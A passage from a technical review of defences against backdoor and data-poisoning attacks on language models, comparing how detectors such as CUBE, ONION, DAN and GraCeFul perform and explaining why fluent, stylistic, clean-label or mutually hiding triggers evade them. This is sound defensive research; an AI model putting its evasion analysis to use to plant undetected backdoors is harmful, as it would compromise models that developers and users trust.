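CUBE takes longer on large models because its encoder is now the model the user wants to fine-tune. On CoQA with AddSent, Wu and colleagues needed 114 minutes to filter the data with CUBE for Llama 2. Fine-tuning without a defence took 252 minutes for three passes, or 84 per pass, so CUBE's single training pass probably accounts for most of the filtering time.

Training on the filtered data then took 120 minutes, for a total of 234 minutes, less than the undefended run. The saving came from discarding about half of the dataset. GraCeFul took 40 minutes to filter the same data and 234 minutes to train on the rest.

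Zhao and colleagues report much shorter times. CUBE took 249 to 964 seconds per dataset, including about 12 minutes for CoQA with AddSent, while their own method took 99 to 209 seconds. They used faster hardware, but their analysis of CUBE's computation also counts only forward passes, dimension reduction and clustering, so they may have left the encoder's training out of the timing or skipped it altogether. If they skipped it, their CUBE results describe a model that had never learned the backdoor, which would be another sign that the malicious sentence alone was enough to separate the poisoned examples.

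Neither paper gives a running time for ONION. Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured its computation on translation data at 1,103 billion operations per example. This is close to GraCeFul's 1,254 billion, even though ONION uses GPT-2, which is far smaller than GraCeFul's 7-billion-parameter model. ONION would need several hundred times as much computation for a CoQA prompt as for an SST-2 sentence because the prompt is longer.

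### Smaller batches and other kinds of data

CUBE's success on these four datasets depends on having thousands of examples in one place. *ProtegoFed* tests the same datasets and attacks in federated learning, where participants train a shared model without pooling their data. With the data divided evenly among 25 participants, each had about 200 examples or fewer, a tenth of them poisoned. CUBE left the ASR above 80% in 14 of 16 tests. Accuracy stayed close to that of the undefended model, so CUBE probably discarded few examples, whether poisoned or clean. About 20 poisoned examples per participant may be too few to form a cluster.

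ONION left the attack success rate above 80% in 11 of those tests and reduced accuracy on WebQA from over 40% to under 10%. Zhao and colleagues also found that CUBE was unreliable on small samples of FreebaseQA and could not run on the smallest.

On general instruction data, Liu and colleagues had more success with ONION. With 1% of Alpaca poisoned and a threshold calibrated to a 5% false-alarm rate, ONION lowered the ASR of CBA on Llama 2 from 89.95% to 11.67%, while clean accuracy fell only from 18.91% to 18.10%. Much of the damage in the question-answering tests may therefore come from a low threshold and from questions that depend on a single name. Even with the calibrated threshold, ONION barely changed the ASR of a trigger based on emotional style.

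CUBE also lost its perfect recall when Liu and colleagues tested it on TREC, where a generative model sorts questions into categories. It found 16% of the CBA poison and none of the poison from four other attacks. The responses in TREC are ordinary category names, so the poisoned examples share no unusual sentence. Fendley and colleagues describe CUBE's results across studies of large language models as mixed. It worked well against style triggers in one study, but had almost no effect in another that used several triggers and little effect against clean-label poison.

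*Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) studies language-model agents, which carry out tasks by taking a series of actions. It reports that GPT-2 perplexity easily detected the trigger "cf" but was ineffective against the backdoors designed for agents.

Llama 2 and Vicuna both date from 2023. Zhao and colleagues tested their own detector on six other models, including Qwen2.5 and GLM-4, but report no CUBE or ONION results for them. Responses in the four main datasets average only about five tokens, so the malicious sentence is longer than the answer before it. The same sentence would be a much smaller part of a response of several hundred words, and CUBE might then be less able to separate the poisoned examples.

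## Triggers that leave no outlier word for ONION

If we ignore a word's effect on the words that follow, ONION gives the word a positive suspicion score only if it is more surprising than the average word in the same text. In a text of n words with an average surprise of A nats, deleting a word with surprise s changes the average to (nA − s)/(n − 1), which is lower than A only if s is higher than A. A rare word such as "cf" nearly always meets this condition, but many other triggers do not, which explains most of the poison ONION misses.

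### Triggers that read fluently

ONION assumes that a trigger makes its text less fluent. Cui and colleagues measured how four attacks changed the average perplexity of SST-2 reviews. The table sets those changes beside the effect of cleaning the training data with ONION, calculated from the benchmark results above:

| Attack | Trigger | Change in average perplexity | Change in ASR after ONION (points) |
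|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | rare word | +413 | −70.1 |
| AddSent | fixed sentence | −142 | −50.2 |
| SynBkd | sentence structure | −167 | +3.2 |
| StyleBkd | writing style | +228 | +6.1 |

The inserted sentence and the syntactic rewrite made the reviews easier to predict. Many SST-2 reviews are fragments, so a plain sentence about watching a movie is probably more predictable than the text around it.

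For example, suppose a 19-word review has a surprise of 6 nats per word, and an attacker inserts a five-word trigger sentence with only 3 nats per word. The perplexity drops from 403 to 216. Deleting one word of the trigger raises it to 239, which gives that word a score of −23. Deleting one word of the review instead lowers it to 210, which gives that word a score of 6. ONION would therefore rate every word of the review as more suspicious than any word of the trigger.

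Real sentences are less even than this, which may be why ONION still halved the ASR of AddSent in the benchmark. An "I" in the middle of a review is abrupt, and "3D" is a fairly unusual word, so either could score above the threshold. In the training-data tests by Qi and colleagues and by Jin and colleagues, most inserted-sentence attacks still worked after cleaning, which is closer to what the arithmetic predicts.

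Tests on larger models gave similar results. Liu and colleagues calibrated ONION to flag about 5% of clean texts and ran it on prompts that opened with a fixed phrase about the current year. It flagged 5.26% of these prompts in AG News and 5.80% in TREC, almost the same share as for clean texts. When the trigger was a sentence structure, ONION flagged 2.40% of the TREC questions rewritten to contain it and 5.80% of the clean ones. On Qwen2.5, cleaning with ONION lowered accuracy on TREC from 96.8% to 92.4%, while the ASR of the sentence-structure attack stayed at 100%.

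*Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied backdoors in adapters, small sets of weights that people share online and add to a language model to specialize it. ONION flagged 5.31% and 3.39% of the examples containing the trigger for two adapters whose trigger was a sentence, and none for two whose trigger was a topic.

ONION also flagged no clean examples in any of the four tests, which suggests that its threshold was strict. A looser threshold might have caught more of the inserted sentences. It would be less likely to catch topic triggers, because the words that identify a topic fit the rest of the prompt and also appear in clean prompts on the same topic.

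### Oddity spread over the whole text

Style transfer makes text less fluent, raising average perplexity by 228. This does not help ONION, which works only when a single word accounts for much of the increase.

Suppose each word in a 19-word review has a surprisal of 5 nats, and restyling raises every word to 5.5. The perplexity increases from 148 to 245. Deleting any one word leaves the average at 5.5 and the perplexity at 245, so ONION gives every word a score of zero. A detector that measured the perplexity of the whole text would register the increase, but it would also flag clean reviews written in unusual prose.

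Liu and colleagues used an emotional tone, such as hostile or humble, as the trigger. They rewrote instructions and news texts in that tone with different words each time, which left no outlier word for ONION to find. After ONION, the ASR on AG News was between 98.25% and 100% on four models, the same as before. On TREC it was 100% on all four. ONION worked much better against CBA, the attack with two trigger words, leaving an ASR of between 1.6% and 50.2% on the same datasets.

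The detection results show why the cleaning had no effect:

| Dataset | Emotional texts flagged (%) | Clean texts flagged (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 5.70 | 5.30 | 57 |
| TREC | 5.80 | 5.80 | 49 |
| Alpaca | 3.50 | 4.40 | 65 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 50% is chance. ONION was at chance on TREC and slightly above it on AG News. On Alpaca, emotional instructions tended to score higher than neutral ones, yet ONION flagged a smaller share of them. Their scores were probably rarely extreme, whereas a few clean instructions contain a very strange word. A lower threshold would catch some of the poisoned instructions but also flag more clean ones.

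Angry text often has capitals and rows of exclamation marks, which a detector could remove. In a separate test on 500 Alpaca instructions, Liu and colleagues normalized the capitals and punctuation and removed the emoji, but the average ASR over four models fell only from 98.4% to 93.1%. The models had also learned to recognize the tone from the wording, so the backdoor still worked without the most visible signs of anger.

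*Cordyceps* uses poisoned examples that have no fixed trigger and rely instead on meaning hidden in ordinary-looking factual prose. When its threshold was set to flag 5% of clean texts, an adapted version of ONION caught 6.3% of these examples, hardly more than chance. It caught 20.4% to 71.8% of the examples from five attacks with fixed triggers.

### Trigger words that hide each other

ONION also relies on a single deletion to expose the trigger. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021) were early to challenge this in *BadPre*. They planted a backdoor in a pre-trained model so that it would carry over to any task a user later trained the model for. To get past ONION at test time, they inserted several trigger words into the text instead of one. They describe this strategy as simple and effective, arguing that when ONION removes one trigger word, the others keep the perplexity high, so the score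 stays small.

The explanation is incomplete because ONION's score is the difference between two perplexities, not their ratio. In the earlier sentence, six ordinary words had 5 nats each and one "cf" had 15, which gave "cf" a score of 471. Adding a second odd word of 15 nats raises the perplexity to 1,808, and deleting either odd word lowers it to 619. Each odd word now scores 1,189, more than twice the single trigger's score.

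For one odd word to hide another, it has to make the other easier to predict. GPT-2 does find a strange word less surprising if the same word has already appeared, because language models readily repeat what is in their context. To a lesser degree, a run of nonsense may also make further nonsense less surprising. If ONION deletes the first odd word, the second loses this advantage and becomes as surprising as the first one was. The following table assumes that the first odd word always has 15 nats, and that the second has 15 when it stands alone:

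| Surprise of the second odd word after the first (nats) | Perplexity with both | Perplexity with either one deleted | Score of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1,808 | 619 | 1,189 |
| 9 | 854 | 619 | 235 |
| 4 | 457 | 619 | −162 |

In the last row, deleting either of the two words raises the text's perplexity, so ONION keeps both. The scores become negative once the second word's surprise falls below 6.43 nats, the average surprise of the sentence with only one odd word in it.

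This would explain why some attacks with several trigger words are easy to detect. CBA puts two different words in separate parts of a prompt, where neither makes the other much easier to predict. In the *Cordyceps* tests, ONION caught 71.8% of the CBA examples, slightly more than the 67.6% of BadNet examples it caught. The four rare words that Wu and colleagues placed side by side are more likely to hide one another. Such hiding may also help explain ONION's poor results against BadNet in Zhao and colleagues' tests, although their setup may have differed.

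Lowering the threshold helps with the leftover trigger words described earlier, but not with hidden trigger words, which have negative scores, unless the user is willing to delete most of the text.

### Program code

ONION's scores depend on how well its language model predicts normal text. GPT-2 was trained mainly on web pages and assigns low probability to most source code. Brackets, abbreviations and invented variable names would therefore get high scores even in clean code, and a calibrated threshold would rise above the scores of many triggers. To check code, a user has to replace GPT-2 with a model trained on code.

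Replacing GPT-2 with a code model doesn't solve every problem. Programmers choose names freely, so an unusual variable name is weak evidence of poisoning. Deleting a bracket or an operator can break a whole statement, so scores are more erratic for clean code than for prose. If the trigger is itself valid code, the new model would score it as fluent, just as GPT-2 does with an inserted sentence.

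In the adapter study, Chen, Sun and colleagues attacked six adapters, including one that turns questions into database queries and one that writes satirical news in Russian. They report ONION results only for the other four, so the study does not show how well ONION works on code or in languages other than English.

### Tests by researchers who propose attacks

Most of the recent evidence against ONION comes from papers that introduce a new attack, including BadPre, the adapter study, the emotion-style study and *Cordyceps*. In their review of published poisoning attacks on large language models, Fendley and colleagues list "input stealthiness" among the measures of an attack, meaning how well poisoned data avoids detection by an algorithm or a person. Attack researchers therefore have a practical reason to test against ONION, since a low detection rate counts in an attack's favour and an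 attack that ONION caught easily would be harder to publish as stealthy.

The best safeguard against misreading a detector's failure is to run the same detector on an attack it should catch. Liu and colleagues did this with CBA, and ONION flagged about half of the CBA texts in AG News and TREC, so a broken implementation did not cause its failure on emotional texts. *Cordyceps* includes five such comparisons. Chen, Sun and colleagues report no ONION result for a rare-word trigger, so it is harder to tell how much of the failure came from the triggers and how much from the strict threshold.

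Even such comparisons depend on the setup. Liu and colleagues found that ONION caught between 5% and 6% of the examples from Sleeper, the attack with the phrase about the current year. *Cordyceps* reported 20.4% for an attack of the same name, also with a 5% false-alarm target. The clean texts were different, and *Cordyceps* added numbers to the ends of the fixed triggers to distinguish several tasks, which may have made the triggers more conspicuous. If so, the added numbers raised ONION's detection rate on fixed triggers and made the new attack look stealthier by comparison.

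Researchers working on defences, not only those developing attacks, have found that ONION fails on fluent sentences. Qi and colleagues reported weak results against inserted sentences when they introduced ONION, and two other teams (Jin and colleagues; Chen, Yang and colleagues) found the same. The results on emotional tone and hidden meaning are newer, and each comes from a single team.

### What could be changed, and at what cost

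**A lower threshold.** *Cordyceps* provides a direct measurement of this change, because it reports how much poison ONION caught with two false-alarm targets. The precision figures below are calculated for a dataset in which 10% of the examples are poisoned, and they assume that ONION flags exactly the intended share of clean texts:

| Attack | Caught, 5% target (%) | Caught, 10% target (%) | Precision, 5% target (%) | Precision, 10% target (%) |
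|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 67.6 | 84.5 | 60 | 48 |
| CBA | 71.8 | 91.5 | 61 | 50 |
| MTBA (several triggers) | 66.1 | 92.9 | 59 | 51 |
| VPI (a fixed phrase) | 30.2 | 68.3 | 40 | 43 |
| Sleeper (a fixed phrase) | 20.4 | 42.2 | 31 | 32 |
| *Cordyceps* | 6.3 | 25.3 | 12 | 22 |

Lowering a threshold normally reduces precision, as it does in the first three rows, but precision increased for the two fixed phrases and *Cordyceps*. Many of those poisoned examples evidently scored just below the stricter threshold, so they were less well hidden than the result at 5% suggests.

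The gain is still too small to protect a model against *Cordyceps*. In a dataset of 1,000 examples with 100 poisoned, the 10% target would remove 25 poisoned examples and 90 clean ones. The remaining 75 would make up 8.5% of the filtered data, down from 10%. For VPI, the same change would leave 32 poisoned examples instead of 70, which could matter for an attack that needs many examples.

No threshold can separate poisoned texts from clean ones when their scores have the same distribution. The AUROC on TREC was 49%, so a threshold that caught half of the emotional questions would probably also flag about half of the clean ones. The threshold of zero that Chen, Zhang and colleagues used flagged most clean examples.

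Replacing GPT-2 with a larger language model should reduce ONION's false alarms, because the larger model should be better at recognizing ordinary names and technical terms. But it should also predict fluent triggers more accurately, which would make their words look even less suspicious. Liu and colleagues computed ONION's scores with GPT-2, so their results don't show what a newer model would change.

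*MSDT* uses a masked language model instead of GPT-2. The masked model predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides, while GPT-2 uses only the words before it. This should help with words that seem unlikely until you read the rest of the sentence. The *MSDT* paper reports better results than existing defences, but only on specific datasets.

Masked scoring also takes more compute. Scoring a whole text takes one pass per word, because the model has to mask each word in turn. Repeating this for every possible deletion brings the total to n² passes for a text of n words, or 361 for a 19-word review, compared with 20 for ONION. Masked scoring offers little against the triggers in this section. The words of a fluent sentence are easy to predict from both sides. Two copies of the same odd word might hide each other even better than with GPT-2, because the model could use each copy to predict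 the other.

**Removing several words together.** The natural way to catch words that hide each other is to remove several at once. In the last row of the table on hiding, deleting both odd words would lower the perplexity from 457 to 148, but ONION misses this drop because it tests each word separately. Testing combinations, however, adds many candidates. A 19-word review has 19 single words, 85 phrases of up to five words and more than half a million possible subsets. Each additional candidate gives a clean text another chance to get a high score by accident, so a user has to raise the threshold to keep the same false-alarm rate.

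The genetic algorithm that Qi and colleagues tested is a version of this. It did better than ONION against inserted sentences but lowered clean accuracy by 5.3 points, and some of the improvement may have come from deleting more words. If a trigger sentence is more predictable than the text around it, removing the whole sentence raises the perplexity, just as removing one of its words does. In the invented example of the five-word sentence, deleting all five words would raise the perplexity from 216 back to 403.

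When the trigger is a tone, rewriting the whole text is more promising than deleting words. Liu and colleagues rewrote emotional Alpaca instructions in a neutral tone while keeping their meaning. The attack success rate fell from 93–99% to zero for all four kinds of emotion, with little change in the quality of ordinary responses.

They rewrote the texts to confirm that the tone activated the backdoor, and they knew which texts to rewrite and what to remove. A defender wouldn't know this and would have to rewrite every incoming prompt, which could change the meaning of some. For training data, rewriting only the prompts carries the same risk as deleting words from them, because the attacker's responses stay in the data.

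## Poison that CUBE's clusters do not isolate

CUBE groups examples into clusters rather than searching for odd words, so a fluent trigger is in principle no harder for it to detect than "cf". It fails when poisoned examples share a cluster with clean ones. It also fails when poisoned examples form the largest cluster for their label, because CUBE then keeps them and drops the clean examples. Either failure can happen with as little as 1% of the data poisoned.

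### Emotional style and four other triggers

Liu and colleagues ran CUBE on TREC, the question-classification dataset, with five attacks that each poisoned 55 of about 5,450 training questions. The numbers of questions in the table follow from the percentages in the paper:

| Trigger | Poisoned questions flagged | Clean questions flagged | Clean questions flagged (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
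| Emotional style | 0 of 55 | 1 | 0.02 | 49.99 |
| Two words (CBA) | 9 of 55 | about 110 | 2.09 | 57.14 |
| Phrase about the year (Sleeper) | 0 of 55 | about 280 | 5.23 | 47.39 |
| Phrase about OpenAI (VPI) | 0 of 55 | about 490 | 9.06 | 45.47 |
| Sentence structure | 0 of 55 | about 810 | 15.04 | 42.48 |

With the emotional trigger, CUBE removed one clean question and none of the poison. All four models that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on the unfiltered data had an attack success rate of 100%, and removing one clean question would hardly have lowered it.

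Liu and colleagues conclude that the emotional questions overlap with the clean ones in the model's representations, so clustering can't separate them. They point to the AUROC, which is almost exactly what chance would give. But CUBE gives each example a yes-or-no verdict, not a graded score, and the AUROC of such a verdict is just the average of two shares:

AUROC = (share of poison flagged + share of clean data kept) / 2 = (0 + 99.98) / 2 = 49.99%

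All five figures in the table fit this formula, so the AUROC shows only that CUBE flagged almost nothing. It does not measure how far apart the two groups were.

Other results in the same paper are evidence against overlap. Liu and colleagues chose emotional style as a trigger because emotional and neutral instructions formed distinct clusters in Llama 2. The average cosine similarity between the vectors of emotional instructions and those of their neutral originals was at most 0.12, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Removing the emotion moved the vectors back towards those of the originals.

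Those comparisons used equally large groups of Alpaca instructions, whereas only 1% of the TREC questions were poisoned. This small number may be why CUBE did not isolate them. Liu and colleagues do not report CUBE's minimum cluster size, and if it was above 55, the poisoned questions could not have formed their own cluster, however distinct they were. The encoder may also have seen too few emotional questions to learn the trigger. A test on AG News, where 1% meant 810 texts, would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports CUBE results only for TREC.

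### A target label with few clean examples

Overlap is an even less convincing explanation for the attacks that use the two fixed phrases. CUBE found none of the poisoned questions and discarded hundreds of clean ones, even though every poisoned question in each attack opens with the same words, which should make them easy to group.

In the sentence-structure test, CUBE discarded 15% of the data but none of the 55 poisoned questions. If those questions had been scattered at random among the clean ones, CUBE would have caught about eight, and the chance of catching none would have been about 1 in 8,000. The poisoned questions probably stayed together in a cluster that CUBE kept.

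The choice of target label may explain why. Liu and colleagues used "Abbreviation", by far the smallest of TREC's six classes, with only 86 of the 5,452 questions in the standard training set. Even at a poison rate of 1%, the poisoned questions made up about 39% of the questions with that label if nearly all of them came from other classes. If the clean questions had split into two clusters of 43, the poisoned ones would have formed the largest cluster, and CUBE would have kept them and dropped the clean ones.

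This is only a guess, because the paper does not report CUBE's results separately for each label. The guess also can't explain the result for the emotional trigger, where CUBE kept nearly every clean question, including those about abbreviations. Still, a user whose data includes a small class should read a few examples from each of that class's clusters before discarding any.

### Poison that already fits its label

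Clean-label poison may be harder to separate because training pushes the model less toward using the trigger. Training changes a model most where its predictions are wrong. If the model gives the correct label probability p, the loss is −ln p, and the push to raise that label's score is proportional to 1 − p.

Suppose a model has learned ordinary sentiment and assigns "positive" a probability of 95% for a review full of praise and 5% for a review full of complaints. An attacker adds the trigger to both reviews and labels both "positive". The review full of complaints exerts a pressure of 0.95 and the review full of praise 0.05, so the praise does far less to teach the model the trigger.

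*Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (You, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) describes the same effect as an obstacle for the attacker. Poisoned text that is easy to classify has little influence on the model, so the model may never learn the backdoor.

But a model can also learn the trigger well without encoding the poison separately. In a relabeled negative review, the complaints are evidence for "negative" and the trigger is evidence for "positive", a combination no clean review has. In a positive review with the trigger, the praise and the trigger are both evidence for "positive", so the review's vector may end up among those of clean positive reviews. The backdoor can still work when the attacker later adds the trigger to a negative review.

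To test this kind of poison, You and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite texts in a chosen style while keeping their content consistent with the target label. The labels were clean, or nearly clean, in the strict sense that Fendley and colleagues use. Five graduate students each labeled the same 600 texts from SST-2, and their majority label differed from the intended one less often for these rewrites than for those from older rewriting attacks.

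The table shows the ASR, in percent, before and after CUBE for RoBERTa models trained at a 1% poison rate. ToxiGen is a collection of machine-written statements labeled for toxicity.

| Dataset | Poisoned texts | Bible style | Plain rewrite | Gen-Z slang | Sports commentary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 69 | 96.7 → 55.5 | 39.7 → 33.8 | 96.6 → 96.2 | 97.5 → 78.7 |
| HSOL | 58 | 99.9 → 99.9 | 85.4 → 88.7 | 89.5 → 71.1 | 95.8 → 96.1 |
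| ToxiGen | 72 | 99.0 → 99.0 | 50.3 → 46.2 | 94.4 → 76.5 | 91.9 → 92.5 |
| AG News | 1,080 | 99.9 → 17.6 | 96.1 → 45.2 | 99.6 → 14.2 | 99.4 → 72.5 |

On the three small datasets, CUBE lowered the ASR by more than ten points in only 4 of 12 tests. On AG News, it did so in all 4 tests, by 27 to 85 points. You et al. averaged each result over three random seeds, so these figures are more reliable than the single runs in the original benchmark. Their paper does not report how many poisoned or clean texts CUBE removed.

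The labels fit the text in every row, so that alone can't explain why CUBE failed on the small datasets. AG News had at least 15 times as many poisoned texts as any other dataset, enough to form a sizeable cluster. Its four topics may also have affected the result.

However, CUBE sometimes failed even when there were many poisoned texts. It left the ASR of a fixed-sentence trigger on AG News at 99.9%, although that attack also used 1,080 texts. In the benchmark by Cui and colleagues, CUBE had reduced the ASR of a similar attack on AG News to 0.58%, but that attack used mixed labels and ten times as much poison. Neither team compared clean-label and dirty-label poison on the same dataset with the same number of examples, which would be necessary to find out which difference mattered.

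### Attacks aimed at latent separability

Unlike Liu's and You's teams, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues designed attacks specifically to defeat clustering. Their 2023 paper, *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, covers image classifiers. (This is not the Qi who led the ONION paper.) Qi's team asked whether every working backdoor leaves a separate group of representations or whether the separation is a side effect of how attackers usually plant backdoors.

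Xiangyu Qi and colleagues built attacks whose trigger predicted the target label less reliably than in a standard attack. The model had to use both the trigger and the ordinary content of the image, and the poisoned images were no longer clearly separate from clean images of the target class.

The backdoors still worked, and the attacks got past several defences that assume latent separability, including spectral signatures and activation clustering. A backdoor therefore does not have to leave a separate cluster. The attacks also required changes only to the training data, which is all that a dishonest data supplier controls.

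It is not known whether the same approach would defeat CUBE on text. Cui and colleagues did not test this kind of attack against CUBE, and neither did You, Liu or Zhao and their colleagues. It would probably work to some extent, because CUBE relies on the same assumption and clean-label poison already gets past CUBE on small datasets. But an attacker can adjust an image's pixels much more finely than a sentence's words, and HDBSCAN can pick out a small, irregular group that a method with exactly two clusters would miss.

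### DAN and the choice of layer

The best evidence that poisoned text is hard to hide in a model's representations comes from DAN, a detector that Chen, Yang and colleagues introduced in 2022. DAN checks incoming texts after training and needs a small set of clean validation texts. For each layer i of the model, it takes the vector hᵢ that represents the whole text and measures its distance from the nearest class of clean texts:

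Mᵢ = minimum over classes c of (hᵢ − μᵢ,c)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (hᵢ − μᵢ,c)

Here μᵢ,c is the average vector of class c, and the covariance matrix Σᵢ describes how much clean vectors vary in each direction. A deviation counts for more in a direction where clean texts hardly vary. DAN then uses the mean and standard deviation of the distances for clean texts to put the layers on a common scale, and takes the largest value from any layer as the text's score.

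With a threshold that rejected 5% of clean validation texts, DAN missed an average of 0.51% of the poisoned test inputs on SST-2 across six attacks. On the Twitter dataset it missed 9.47%.

Checking every layer was essential. In a separate comparison of four attacks on SST-2, DAN missed 0.77% of the poison when it used all layers and 69.55% when it used only the last. When the trigger was an inserted sentence, the distance separated poisoned from clean texts with an AUROC of 99.86% in BERT's tenth layer but only 75.21% in its twelfth and last layer.

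CUBE clusters only the last layer, which may be one of the worse layers for finding poison. But distance from clean data does not by itself determine whether poisoned texts form a separate group, and a compact group of them can lie quite close to clean texts. CUBE still removed most of the effect of the fixed-sentence attack on SST-2 in its original benchmark. Clustering a middle layer would be a simple change to CUBE, but neither team tested it.

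Chen, Yang and colleagues also tested DAN against an attacker who tries to hide the poison from it. They added a penalty to the training of the poisoned model that pulled the representations of poisoned texts towards those of clean ones. The table gives the share of poisoned test inputs that DAN then missed on SST-2:

| Attack | Missed, ordinary attack (%) | Missed, adaptive attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
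| Rare word | 0.00 | 1.48 |
| Fixed sentence | 0.27 | 10.16 |
| EP, which alters only the model's vector for the trigger word | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The penalty made the distances smaller overall, but in some layers the poisoned texts remained far from the clean ones. DAN uses the largest distance, so one such layer is enough to flag a text.

This leaves open the question that the image study raised. Adding the penalty requires control over training, which a data supplier does not have, and Chen, Yang and colleagues did not test attacks that make the trigger a less reliable clue. Even without an adaptive attack, DAN missed 44.92% of the texts with an inserted sentence when the model was DeBERTa, a more recent relative of BERT.

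### When most of the data is poisoned

CUBE keeps the largest cluster, so even perfect separation does not help at high poison rates. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, CUBE's average F1 was 50% or less when more than half of the data was poisoned.

That result is worse than it sounds, because a high F1 is easier to get when more of the data is poisoned. A detector that flagged every example would have an F1 of 67% if half of the data were poisoned and 95% if 90% were. CUBE must therefore have kept a large part of the poison in many of the tests, as expected from the majority rule.

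### When only a few examples are poisoned

Zhao and colleagues also found that CUBE had a much lower F1 than their own detector when no more than 5% of the data was poisoned. This does not mean that CUBE missed the poison. It flagged an average of 27% of the examples in the four datasets when none were poisoned. If it flagged the same share of clean examples at other poison rates and caught all the poison, its scores would be:

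| Poison rate (%) | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 29 | 46 |
| 5 | 100 | 17 | 28 |
| 1 | 100 | 4 | 7 |

An F1 of 7% would look like a complete failure even though the filter had removed every poisoned example. At low poisoning rates, recall and the ASR after retraining better indicate whether the backdoor has survived.

CUBE normally drops small clusters and noise points, so a small amount of poison survives mainly when it joins the main clean cluster. Poison tends to join that cluster if it lies close to the clean data and to become noise if it lies far away. CUBE may also remove only some of the poison, for example by dropping 40 of 69 poisoned SST-2 reviews as noise and keeping the other 29.

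Some attacks need very few examples. The 55 emotional questions and the 69 Bible-style reviews each planted a backdoor with an ASR above 96%. Both groups would be too small to form a cluster if the minimum size were 100. On AG News, poisoning 0.5% of the data, or about 405 texts, gave the emotional trigger an ASR of at least 99.9% on seven models.

### Why pretraining data is a different problem

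In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which showed that a backdoor may need about the same number of poisoned documents however large the dataset is. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and gave the larger models proportionally more text. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

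For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text. The poison rate, which most tests of CUBE hold fixed, is therefore a poor measure of danger in a very large dataset. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. Adding clean data to a suspect batch can keep the poison from becoming the largest cluster, but it may do little to weaken the backdoor if CUBE misses the poison.

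No published test of CUBE comes close to these conditions. AG News, the largest dataset in CUBE's original benchmark, has 108,000 texts. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on about 260 billion tokens. At 1,000 tokens per document, that would be 260 million documents, of which roughly one in a million would be poisoned. Storing a vector of 768 numbers for each document would take about 800 gigabytes, before any clustering.

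CUBE also needs an encoder that has learned the backdoor, so using it on pretraining data would require pretraining an extra model on the suspect text. A small model would take less compute and, judging by this study, could learn the backdoor from the same 250 documents. But it would have to be trained on the entire dataset, because a random 5% sample would contain only about 12 of those documents.

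Pretraining text also has no labels to guide CUBE's choice of clusters, and it covers so many subjects that the largest cluster would probably hold only a small part of the data. Keeping only that cluster would discard most of the text. Discarding only the small clusters would lose less, but a cluster of a few hundred similar documents could as easily be recipes from one website or manuals for one machine as poison.

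The poisoned documents in this study contained long stretches of gibberish, so checking each document's perplexity might find them without any clustering. That check would not work for a backdoor with fluent output. Souly and colleagues leave open whether so few documents could plant more complex behaviour.

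## Later detectors that change the signal or the decision rule

CUBE and ONION each compute a signal for every example (hidden states for CUBE, changes in perplexity for ONION) and then apply a rule to decide what to discard. Later methods change the signal, the rule, or both. GraCeFul and GradSentry, the two methods whose papers tested CUBE on question-answering data, use gradients instead of hidden states. RFTC looks for poison in the responses.

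### GraCeFul clusters gradients

Wu and colleagues use the gradient of the output layer, meaning the change an example would make to the weights that turn hidden states into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Zhao and colleagues write this gradient as a sum over the tokens the model has to predict:

G = Σₜ (pₜ − eₜ) hₜᵀ

Here pₜ lists the model's probabilities for all possible tokens at position t, eₜ has a 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others, and hₜ is the hidden state. Tokens that the model already predicts well add almost nothing to the sum, so most of it comes from surprising ones. An invitation to click a link is surprising after the answer "Stockholm", and because every poisoned response ends with the same invitation, it shifts the gradients of all poisoned examples in a similar way.

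GraCeFul goes from gradients to verdicts in four steps:

1. It computes the gradient of each example separately, before any fine-tuning. For Llama 2, with 32,000 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, each gradient has about 131 million numbers.
2. It applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites this table of numbers as a sum of waves, much as JPEG compression does with an image. It keeps only the slowest waves, 1/64 of the total.
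3. It shortens the result to 32 numbers with PCA.
4. It groups examples whose vectors point in similar directions, using hierarchical clustering, until there are two clusters. It then discards the smaller one.

Wu and colleagues chose the transform because earlier research found that models learn a backdoor faster than the ordinary task at low frequencies. Their ablation study varies the layer and the clustering algorithm but not the transform, so it doesn't show how much the transform contributes. The layer matters a great deal. With gradients from an adapter in the first layer, the attack success rate (ASR) on FreebaseQA stayed between 60% and 99%.

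In the GraCeFul paper's Llama 2 tests, the method reduced the ASR to 0% on all four datasets. It found at least 98.4% of the poisoned examples in FreebaseQA, NQ and CoQA, with an F1 above 99%. On WebQA it found only 87% to 89% but flagged no clean examples, and accuracy stayed within two points of the undefended model's.

GraCeFul avoids the computation of training an encoder, but its model has therefore not learned the trigger from the suspect data. It probably detects the malicious sentence in the response rather than the trigger. If the poisoned responses were ordinary category names, as in TREC, the gradients might reflect little more than a wrong label, and in clean-label poison the label would be correct.

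The two-cluster rule also splits the data when none of it is poisoned. Zhao and colleagues found that GraCeFul then discarded 4% of FreebaseQA, 8% of NQ, 22% of CoQA and 48% of WebQA. When more than half of the data is poisoned, the smaller cluster is likely to be the clean one. GraCeFul's average F1 in that case was 50% or less.

GraCeFul needs the model's weights, so it cannot be used on models available only through an online service. Wu and colleagues' main experiments do not include an attack designed to evade it.

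### GradSentry scores each gradient separately

GradSentry keeps the output-layer gradient but drops the transform and the clustering. It crops the gradient to an eighth of its rows and columns and breaks it down into simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. A large first value and small later ones mean that one pattern dominates. Zhao and colleagues measure how evenly the strength is spread over the k largest singular values, σ₁ to σₖ, with k = 16:

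pⱼ = σⱼ / (σ₁ + … + σₖ)

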